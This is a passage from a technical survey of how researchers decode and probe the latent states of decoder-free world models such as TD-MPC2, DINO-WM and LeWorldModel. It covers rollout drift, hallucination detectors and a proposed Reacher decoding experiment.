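A published image decoder trained on TD-MPC2's frozen latents is hard to find, though one may exist in a code repository. The closest match is *Valdi*, in which Lindenberg and Chitta built a TD-MPC-style agent that predicts future latents with a diffusion model. They tested it on CarRacing, a driving game that shows only the nearest part of the track.

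Lindenberg and Chitta used their post-hoc decoder to measure how varied the model's predictions were. They generated 100 imagined futures from the same frame and actions, decoded the last latent of each, and computed the average LPIPS distance between the pictures. With one diffusion step, the model usually predicted a single continuation of the track. With more steps, the pictures varied much more but the driving got slightly worse, though the difference was within the variation between the two training runs. Varied and plausible pictures of the future therefore did not help this agent. LPIPS here measures only how much the pictures differ from each other, so it cannot show whether the model imagined each kind of track as often as it occurs in the real game.

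Other teams have examined TD-MPC2's latents without decoding them into images. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) plots the latents as curves for 80 tasks and describes TD-MPC2's curves as noisier and more scattered than those of its own method. The curves show which latents lie close together but not what they represent. They were made with locally linear embedding, a nonlinear projection, and de Vries and colleagues avoided such projections because they can distort a model's structure. *Before We Adapt* (2026) instead trained probes on TD-MPC latents to recover an agent's room, direction and position. How much the probes recovered, and how well this held up in new surroundings, depended on the agent's type of observation.

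In the most detailed study, *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and LeWorldModel on three simple tasks (Reacher, CartPole and a pendulum), once from images and once from the true physical state. They then froze the models and trained small nonlinear probes to recover positions, angles and speeds. They reported each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets.

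Across the three models, errors were 0 to 7 per cent for positions and angles in most conditions, and 3 to 22 per cent for speeds. Models trained from images did clearly worse on speeds. One of the angles in Reacher is the shoulder joint's, which a value-equivalent model could ignore. If TD-MPC2's errors are also low in this task, the model keeps the arm's absolute orientation even though its losses don't require it.

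Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested the dynamics with a score they call latent rollout consistency. They had the model predict a sequence of latents from recorded actions and compared these with the encodings of the real observations. A score of 100 per cent means a perfect match, and 0 means the prediction is no better than always predicting the average latent. For TD-MPC2 in CartPole, the score after ten steps was 97.4 per cent for the agent trained from physical states and 29.6 per cent for the agent trained from images.

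Much of this gap came from missing speed information. When the team gave the image-based agent the true speeds along with each image, its score after ten steps rose to 80.8 per cent, and the error of the speed probe fell from 11.5 to 1.9 per cent. TD-MPC2's reward changed little because the agent could already solve the task with poor predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may compensate for the dynamics network's errors. A decoded ten-step prediction from such an agent could therefore show the pole at the wrong angle even if the agent balances it well.

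Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized*, asked whether TD-MPC2 had learned a pendulum's motion or only memorised examples of it. Their agent received 32 numbers that a fixed random network computed from the pendulum's state. After training, they fitted a very simple post-hoc regression decoder, the linear map ŷ = Wz + b, from latents back to these numbers. They used it to turn predicted latents into paths and scored how closely each path followed the simulator's, with 1 for a perfect path and 0 for a prediction that nothing moves.

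The design is useful because it includes a baseline that looks up the most similar stored situation and replays what followed. Ten steps ahead, the standard TD-MPC2 agent scored 0.58 and the baseline scored 0.28. The agent was significantly better in six of the seven configurations tested. It was significantly better in only two configurations five steps ahead, and in none 25 steps ahead, where the standard agent scored −0.01.

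The team then changed the latent to correspond to pushing the pendulum into a different state, and compared the predicted response with the simulator's. For the standard agent, the relative error of the response was 1.61 after ten steps, while predicting no response would give an error of 1. The decoded paths were better than memorised ones, but the responses to interventions were mostly wrong. The team notes that a linear map may miss information stored nonlinearly, and the study covers only one task.

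### An experiment for images

These studies suggest that TD-MPC2's latents retain positions well, but they don't show what happens to visual details the task does not need. A post-hoc image decoder could show this. Reacher is a suitable task because its target is small and matters for the reward, like the ball in Breakout. The experiment would add a second disc of the same size as the target but in another colour, with no effect on the reward. The pixel loss would then weight both discs equally, although the agent needs only the target.

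*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) provides a precedent for the expected result. It describes a convolutional decoder trained on a frozen JEPA-type world model called LeWAM. In Push-T, irrelevant objects were almost completely absent from the decoded predictions, which agrees with linear probe results. In a robot block-lifting task, the irrelevant blocks were either missing or in the wrong place, and the paper attributes the misplaced ones to the decoder.

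The experiment would have five parts.

1. **Agents.** Train TD-MPC2 on the modified task from 64 × 64 images, with four separate training runs, and freeze the results. Confirm that the agents reach the target reliably.
2. **Data.** The discs stay in place during an episode, so long episodes would contain few different arrangements. Record 20,000 episodes of ten steps, half with random actions and half with the agent's own. Keep a fifth of the episodes for testing.
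3. **Decoders.** Decode the 512 numbers that the dynamics network receives and returns, as *LePlanner* does for its own world model, so that the same decoder can later read predictions. Train one regression decoder with ordinary squared error, one in which each disc counts as much as the rest of the picture, and one diffusion decoder.
4. **Baselines.** Train the same decoders on an untrained copy of the encoder. Also train an encoder of the same size together with a decoder for reconstruction, to check that 512 numbers are enough to draw both discs. Test every decoder with shuffled latents, and train probes for the position of each disc.
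5. **Score.** Count a hit if the decoder draws a disc of the right colour within three pixels of its true centre. If the discs can appear anywhere in an area of 40 × 40 pixels, a random guess hits in π · 3² / 1,600 = 1.8 per cent of cases.

| Target | Irrelevant disc | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn correctly | At chance | The latent keeps what the reward depends on and drops an equally large detail that it doesn't |
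| Drawn correctly | Drawn correctly | The latent keeps details that no loss term requires, and the untrained encoder shows whether training played any part |
| Drawn correctly only by the reweighted decoder | Either | The ordinary pixel loss hides small objects, as it may have done in Breakout |
| At chance for all decoders and the probe | At chance | The latent may record the target only relative to the arm |

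In the last case, the agent would have merged rotated scenes, and the arm would be blurred too. Researchers could confirm this with a probe for the distance and direction from the fingertip to the target, measured relative to the arm. If that probe succeeded, the agent would have retained everything it needs, even though the pictures are blurred.

Once the decoders work on real frames, researchers can apply them to the dynamics network's predictions. TD-MPC2 should be better suited to this than plain MuZero, because its embedding-prediction term trains each predicted latent to match the encoding of the real frame. But its standard configuration trains this match over only three steps, so a decoder trained on encoded frames may not be reliable for predictions further ahead.

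## Decoding long imagined rollouts

A world model predicts many steps ahead by using its own output as its next input. Starting from the embedding of a real frame, the predictor P computes ẑₖ₊₁ = P(ẑₖ, aₖ), where aₖ is the action at step k. Errors in each prediction carry into later ones and usually grow, as they did in MuZero and TD-MPC2. Researchers decode such rollouts to see where a model goes wrong, but they normally train the decoder only on embeddings of real frames. For example, *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trained a convolutional decoder to rebuild real frames from DINOv2's patch features, then used it to visualise the world model's predictions of those features. V-JEPA 2-AC's decoder was also trained only on real frames.

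With each step of a rollout, the latent can move further from the latents the decoder was trained on. A bad frame may then come from an error in the world model or the decoder. The decoder may also turn a wrong latent into a familiar picture, so a good frame doesn't show that the latent is right.

### How one latent can give two pictures

Suppose an encoder stores the angle θ of a pole as the point (cos θ, sin θ), which lies on a circle of radius 1. At every step, the predictor turns the point 1 degree too far and moves it 5 per cent closer to the centre. After 20 steps the angle is 20 degrees off and the radius is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, while the embedding of every real frame has radius 1.

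Suppose decoder A draws the pole fainter as the radius shrinks, while decoder B draws a solid pole at the latent's angle whatever the radius is. The radius is always 1 for real frames, so both decoders draw identical pictures of them, and no test on real frames can distinguish the two. At step 20 of the rollout, A draws a faint pole and B draws a solid one. A viewer would probably conclude from A's picture that the model had become uncertain, and from B's that it was confident and wrong.

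If shrinkage were the predictor's only mistake, B's pictures would be perfect throughout the rollout. The latent would still be 0.64 away from the correct one at step 20, so a planner that compares latents with the embedding of a goal image would get the wrong distance. Decoding the embeddings of the real frames as a control, as V-JEPA 2-AC's developers did, would not reveal this error, because those embeddings all have radius 1.

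### Training the decoder on the rollout

Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, tried to remove the mismatch during training. They tested this on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable patterns such as flame fronts. The system is chaotic, so tiny errors grow until any forecast fails, and forecasts are judged by how long they last. An encoder compresses the state at 64 points along a line into 32 numbers, a predictor advances these by 0.1 time units per step, and a decoder turns them back into 64 values.

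In the standard version, the decoder trains on latents of real states and on predictions one step ahead. Shah and Shrestha added a loss term that decodes the whole rollout and compares it with the true future states u:

L = (1/K) Σₖ ‖D(ẑₜ₊ₖ) − uₜ₊ₖ‖²

They used K = 128 steps. The term adds no parameters and lengthens training by 5 to 10 per cent.

Their main measure is valid prediction time, the time until the decoded forecast's error first exceeds half of the system's normal variation. The new term raised it from 3.87 to 6.97 time units, or from about 39 steps to about 70. A forecast that nothing changes stays valid for 2.4 time units. The new term improved the result in all ten configurations that the pair had fixed in advance, by factors of 1.71 to 2.50, and the 3.87 and 6.97 figures come from random seeds that they had not used to choose the configuration. The tests were careful but covered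 only one simulated system. A model that predicts the 64 values directly, without a latent state, reached 7.00 when it trained on its own rollouts.

Shah and Shrestha compared decoding errors at equal latent error to find out whether the decoder itself had improved. They defined latent error as the distance between the predicted latent and the latent of the true state, divided by the average distance between latents of unrelated states, so a value of 1 means that the prediction is as far off as a randomly chosen state would be on average. At a latent error of 0.3, the standard decoder's decoding error was 0.38 and the new one's was 0.28. At 0.4, the decoding errors were 0.52 and 0.47. They conclude that the new decoder handles off-distribution latents better. The predictor also improved, since its latents had drifted by 0.33 instead of 0.39 after 3.9 time units.

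The conclusion about the decoder is plausible, but different errors can move the latent by the same distance. In the pole example, shrinking the radius by 35 per cent and turning the point by 20 degrees both move the latent by about 0.35, but Decoder B draws the right pole only in the first case. The new loss also trains the encoder and the predictor, so it may have led them to make errors that have little effect on the decoded image. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that they have not separated the three networks' contributions. A direct test would freeze the standard model and train only a new decoder on its rollouts.

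They also varied the size of the latent. As it grew from 16 to 48 numbers, valid prediction time fell from 3.00 to 2.27 for the standard version and rose from 4.20 to 5.67 for the new one. They suggest that a wider latent lets a rollout drift in more directions that the decoder was never trained on. If that holds elsewhere, the mismatch could be severe for DINO-WM, whose latent has 75,264 numbers per frame. But they did this analysis after the fact on four sizes, and the predictor grew along with the latent.

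The scaled distance is useful for any decoded rollout in a simulator or a recorded video, because it needs no decoder. Researchers can encode the true future frame and compare it with the prediction:

| Predicted latent and true embedding | Decoded and real frame | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Match | The prediction is right |
| Close | Differ | The decoder is weak, or the embedding represents an important detail by a very small difference |
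| Far apart | Match | The decoder hides the error, or the latents differ in something the picture doesn't show |
| Far apart | Differ | The prediction is wrong, but the picture may not show how |

### When the decoder corrects the model

Researchers could apply the same idea to a finished decoder-free model by freezing it and training a decoder on its rollouts, with the true future frames as targets. With squared error, the best output for a latent ẑ would be the average of all the frames that really followed when the model predicted ẑ:

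D*(ẑ) = E[oₜ₊ₖ | ẑₜ₊ₖ = ẑ]

This is a forecast based on ẑ, which is different from a picture of the scene that ẑ stands for.

In the pole example, the radius after k steps is 0.95ᵏ, so a decoder trained on rollouts can work out k from the radius, turn the pole back by k degrees and draw it at the right angle. The decoded rollout would look flawless even though the latent at step 20 was 20 degrees off. A planner using this model would steer the pole to the wrong angle, and the decoded images would not show why.

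By the data-processing inequality, a deterministic predictor's latent can't contain more information about the future than the first embedding and the actions do. In an extreme case, the predictor could simply store that embedding and the list of actions, and a strong enough decoder could learn the physics itself and draw every future frame correctly. The decoded picture therefore doesn't show how much of the predicting the predictor has done and how much it has left to the decoder.

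Shah and Shrestha want accurate forecasts, so it doesn't matter to them which network corrects an error. It does matter for interpretation, because a decoder trained on rollouts may hide the model's mistakes. The decoder that Guei and colleagues trained along with MuZero could do this for predictions up to five steps ahead.

Adding random noise to real embeddings, as Zheng and colleagues did for their image decoders, partly solves this problem. The noise is independent of the true future, so the decoder can't learn the predictor's systematic errors from it. But the decoder still learns to turn unfamiliar latents into familiar pictures, which makes it more like decoder B than decoder A. In the pole example, it would show the wrong angle but hide the shrinkage.

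Another option is to train both decoders and compare their pictures. The decoder trained on real frames draws, roughly, a scene whose embedding resembles ẑ. A planner interprets ẑ the same way when it measures the distance to a goal embedding. The decoder trained on rollouts draws what can be inferred from ẑ given how rollouts encode scenes. If a cup is in the right place only in the second picture, the rollout has kept the cup's position but encoded it in a way that would make the planner's distance misleading.

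### Three kinds of hallucination

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied the same failures in a model that has its own decoder. They call a rollout hallucinated if it looks fluent and plausible but departs from what would really happen. Their 350-million-parameter world model follows the design of Dreamer 4. An autoencoder trains first on video frames, then stays frozen while a separate network learns to predict its compressed codes. They trained the model on 200 simulated tasks, from robot arms to Atari games, and held out ten more.

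They distinguish three kinds of hallucination, according to the part of the model that fails:

| Kind | What happens | How they detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | The autoencoder redraws an unfamiliar scene as a familiar one | Rebuild a real frame without predicting anything |
| Action-marginalised | The predicted future hardly depends on the action | Shuffle the actions among examples; the prediction error rises by less than 10 per cent |
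| Scene-diverging | Something physically implausible happens, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point | Compare the rollout with simply repeating the last real frame; the rollout is no better |

Their example of perceptual hallucination is a maze that was not in the training data. The reconstructed image had the agent and the goal in the right places, but the walls came from a different maze in the training set. Every later prediction started from the wrong maze. Someone who saw only the decoded rollout could easily blame the predictor for letting the agent walk through a wall, when the error occurred before the first predicted step.

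The scores for the ten unseen tasks show how much a weak decoder can distort measurements of a predictor's quality. The autoencoder rebuilt frames from familiar tasks with a PSNR of 38.3 decibels and frames from unseen tasks with only 17.3. Hansen and Wang then trained only the predictor on new data from the unseen tasks, collected with random actions. In pixels, the rollouts hardly improved and remained 11.3 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. But the predictor had become much more sensitive to actions, since shuffling them multiplied its error by 1.29 before the extra training and by 1.73 afterwards. This improvement was largely invisible in the pixel score because every frame passed through the same bad decoder. When they also retrained the autoencoder, the rollouts became 2.7 decibels better than repeating the last frame.

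Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, meaning the model fails where it has seen few examples. For their model, this is supported by large gains from only 50 new episodes per task and a smaller gain from sampling all tasks equally often in training. They tested a single design in simulation and note that much larger models and real robot data may behave differently.

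### The round-trip residual

To detect hallucination without knowing the true future, Hansen and Wang propose three measurements. One counts how much the predictor's estimate changes during the last denoising steps, and another how much predictions differ when the random noise changes. The third is a re-encoding check on the predicted latent:

u = ‖ẑ − f(D(ẑ))‖

A latent unlike any real embedding should not be recovered when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. Each of the three measurements is divided by the typical amount of change between frames, because busy scenes raise all of them.

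Across about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each measurement correlated strongly with rollout quality (a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude). Some of this correlation may come from motion. Rollout quality is the gain over repeating the last frame, which is hard to beat when little moves, and the residual is divided by motion, which raises it in still scenes. A separate test checked how well each measurement picked out diverging rollouts, using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is guessing). The residual scored 0.919, and the amount of motion alone scored 0.927. The residual was better than motion at finding predictions that ignored the action (0.887 compared with 0.803), although it was meant to detect perceptual errors.

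The pole example also shows that the residual can detect shrinkage but not rotation. If a decoder like B draws a solid pole and the encoder puts it back on the circle, the shrinkage after 20 steps gives a residual of 0.64. If the predictor had only rotated the point, the residual would be zero even though the pole was 20 degrees off.

In a decoder-free model, u also includes the errors of the post-hoc decoder, since nobody designed the encoder and decoder to work together. Researchers therefore need to measure the residual for embeddings of real frames, and only an excess over this baseline is evidence about the rollout. The baseline also helps show whether the encoder or the decoder caused an error, which the picture alone cannot show. Suppose a post-hoc decoder draws familiar walls for an unseen maze. If the encoder recorded the new walls, re-encoding the picture gives a different embedding,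 so the residual is large and the decoder is at fault. If the encoder mapped the new maze to the embedding of the familiar one, the residual is small and the decoder drew what it received.

### States that can't be reached

Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, define hallucination without any reference to pictures. Let R(zₜ, aₜ) be the set of states that can really follow state zₜ after action aₜ. A predicted latent is hallucinated if it lies outside this set, which means that the real environment has a negligible probability of producing it. They separate two cases:

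- No action could lead from zₜ to the predicted state. For example, a wall dissolves or an object appears from nowhere.
- The predicted state is possible, but only after a different action.

A rollout is hallucinated if any predicted state is unreachable with the actions taken so far. A prediction that differs from what happened is still acceptable if chance could have produced it. A definition based on error alone would count every wrong guess about a random event as a hallucination.

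Their detector is a network trained on real transitions with noise added to the second state. It learns which way to move a noisy state to make it a more probable successor of zₜ. If it outputs a large move for a predicted latent, the prediction is suspect. The team applied the detector to two frozen DINO-WM models trained on simple navigation tasks, and used a decoder only to inspect results. The detector distinguished good predictions from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.80 in one task and 0.69 in the other, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple baseline.

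These scores don't quite test the definition. The environments contain no randomness, so only one state can follow each action, and any error puts a prediction outside the set. The team labelled predictions with above-median error as incorrect. The AUROC therefore measures how well the detector finds larger errors, and it gives little evidence of whether the detector would wrongly flag an acceptable guess about a random event. The detector also doesn't receive the action as input, so in principle it can't recognise a state that only a different action could have produced. Adding the action to its input made no difference in these tests.

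Errors were concentrated in fewer patches deep into a rollout. The fifth of the patch vectors that the detector ranked as most suspicious accounted for over 80 per cent of the total error there, compared with about a third in one-step predictions. In the maze task, the decoded frames at first agreed with the real ones, but by step 17 the imagined agent was in a part of the maze that the real agent never visited. Since the agent is small, such a frame can look right almost everywhere and have a good average score. The detector's map of suspicious patches can show a viewer where to look, and it identified the erroneous patches about equally well at every depth tested.

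Alrasheed and colleagues also tried to correct predictions by moving them in the direction given by the network. A single correction reduced the latent error in almost every case, but only by 6.4 per cent in one task and 3.0 per cent in the other. They explain that part of each error moves the latent away from all reachable states, and the rest moves it to a different reachable state. A correction towards plausible states can remove only the first part. The same limit applies to a decoder that pulls drifted latents back to familiar pictures, which can make the picture more plausible but still show the agent in the wrong corridor.

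### Reading the rollouts of decoder-free planners

Several teams have drawn conclusions from decoded rollouts of planners that need no decoder to act.

**DINO-WM.** Zhou and colleagues treat the decoder as optional but also use it to score the model. They report that, on their hardest tasks, the LPIPS distance between decoded predictions and real frames was 56 per cent better than for the best earlier model. This score depends on both the world model and its decoder, so a rival with equally good predictions but a blurrier decoder would score worse, and a decoder that sharpened wrong latents would score better. To compare the predictors alone, one could subtract from each model's error its own error on reconstructions of real frames, although this correction covers only latents on which the decoder trained. Planning, which was tested without the decoder, gives stronger evidence that DINO-WM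 predicts better. The team reports success rates 45 per cent higher on average than those of earlier work on the hardest tasks. Zhou and colleagues also found that training the predictor on the decoder's loss made the model perform worse, as Maes and colleagues found when they added reconstruction to LeWorldModel.

LeWorldModel's decoded predictions lose the gripper's orientation, and this finding is sound because a probe gave the same result. It shows what the latent leaves out, but it doesn't measure how accurate the rollout is many steps ahead.

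*LePlanner*, whose controller plans with a frozen LeWorldModel, tested its Push-T decoder on held-out frames from the stored dataset and on fresh frames. The decoder beat the average training image by a factor of 7.1 on the held-out frames and 3.7 on the fresh ones. The first test split the data by frame rather than by episode, so the training set probably contained near-copies of the test frames. Holding out whole episodes avoids this problem when testing decoders on video.

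The team uses the blurry Push-T pictures only to judge the position and rough shape of the block, and a second measurement supports that reading. The latent error rose smoothly from 0.009 to 0.074 over five blocks of actions, and the imagined block stayed close to the real one.

The two-room task is harder to judge. Its decoder reconstructs real frames almost exactly, with a PSNR of 54.8 decibels. In the published rollout, the latent error jumped from 0.10 in the first block of actions to about 1.85 in the second. That is close to the error of about 2 expected between two unrelated frames, because LeWorldModel's training pushes each number in the embedding towards a variance of 1. The decoded frames show the imagined agent stuck at the dividing wall while the real agent goes through the door. The team blames the world model for this difference, and the large latent error confirms that the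 later latents are wrong. But the reconstructions test the decoder only on real embeddings, so they don't confirm that these latents represent an agent at the wall.

The paper's explanation, that a smooth predictor crosses a wall when it should not, also doesn't fit the picture, in which the imagined agent stops at the wall. In addition, only the first block was complete and the team had to pad the others, so some of the jump may come from the padding. Researchers could check the picture with a simulator by placing the agent where the decoded frame shows it, rendering and encoding that scene, and measuring how far the result is from the predicted latent. If the distance were small, the picture would be a fair reading of the latent.

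**LeWAM.** In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, distractors (irrelevant moving objects) almost vanished from decoded Push-T rollouts, but some appeared in the wrong place in the block-lifting task. The researchers think these misplaced distractors came from the decoder rather than the latent, and linear probes mostly support this. In the lifting task, probes of LeWAM's latent explained none of the variation in the distractors' positions, compared with 86 per cent for a similar model trained on a reconstruction-based code.

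The team doesn't explain why the distractors vanish in one task and move in the other, but averaging may account for the difference. In Push-T, one distractor is a dot that travels along a looping path, so a decoder without access to its position would spread it thinly over the whole path. The distractors in the lifting task are large boxes that wobble. If they wobble around a fixed place, the average picture contains a fairly solid box there, usually slightly out of position. Both results would then follow if the latent lacks the distractors' positions and the decoder draws the average. The linear probes could have missed a position encoded nonlinearly, so it would still be worth checking whether the decoded box moves when only the real box does.

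In LeWAM's pictures, the rotation of the T-shaped block was unclear both for frames the model received and for frames it imagined, so the rollout can't be the only cause of the blur.

**Planning or prediction?** *Mind the Gap* added a second, slower planning level to LeWorldModel to choose intermediate goals for the original planner. For Push-T goals 50 steps away, this lowered the success rate from 52.7 to 38.7 per cent. The team inferred from recognisable decoded scenes that planning, not prediction, was at fault. On their own, these scenes would be weak evidence, because a recognisable scene may be the wrong one, and a decoder like B turns almost any latent into a recognisable scene.

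Other tests in the study support the same inference without relying on the decoder. Replacing the planner's intermediate goals with embeddings of real future frames raised the success rate to 73.3 per cent, so the lower level could carry out good goals. For the intermediate goal, the model's prediction error was 0.081 with recorded actions and 0.347 with actions the planner had chosen. This comparison is not conclusive, because a different but equally good route would also raise the error. The final state provides stronger evidence. The model predicted that the planner's actions would end far closer to the goal (0.011) than the recorded actions (0.216), although the recorded actions had in fact reached it. The planner had apparently found actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. The inference that planning is at fault therefore holds up, but a more accurate predictor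 would presumably leave the planner fewer errors to exploit.

The decoded pictures of the planner's intermediate goals were blurry and showed no clear position for the block. The blur alone could mean that the decoder had never trained on such latents. When the team restricted the search to actions similar to those in the training data, the pictures became sharper and the success rate rose to 48.7 per cent. The rate reached 64.0 per cent when the planner's lower level also worked through a fixed list of goals.

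This study decoded latents that a planner had chosen, whereas the published LeWAM rollouts used recorded actions. Recorded actions keep a rollout close to situations in the training data, where the predictor and decoder are most accurate. A planner tries many action sequences and keeps the one with the best predicted result, so it tends to select sequences whose results the predictor overestimates. When LeWAM's planner searched freely over actions, the success rate fell to between 3 and 8 per cent for every model in the comparison. The decoded rollouts with recorded actions did not reveal this problem. Researchers who want to detect it should decode the latents of the plans that the planner chose.
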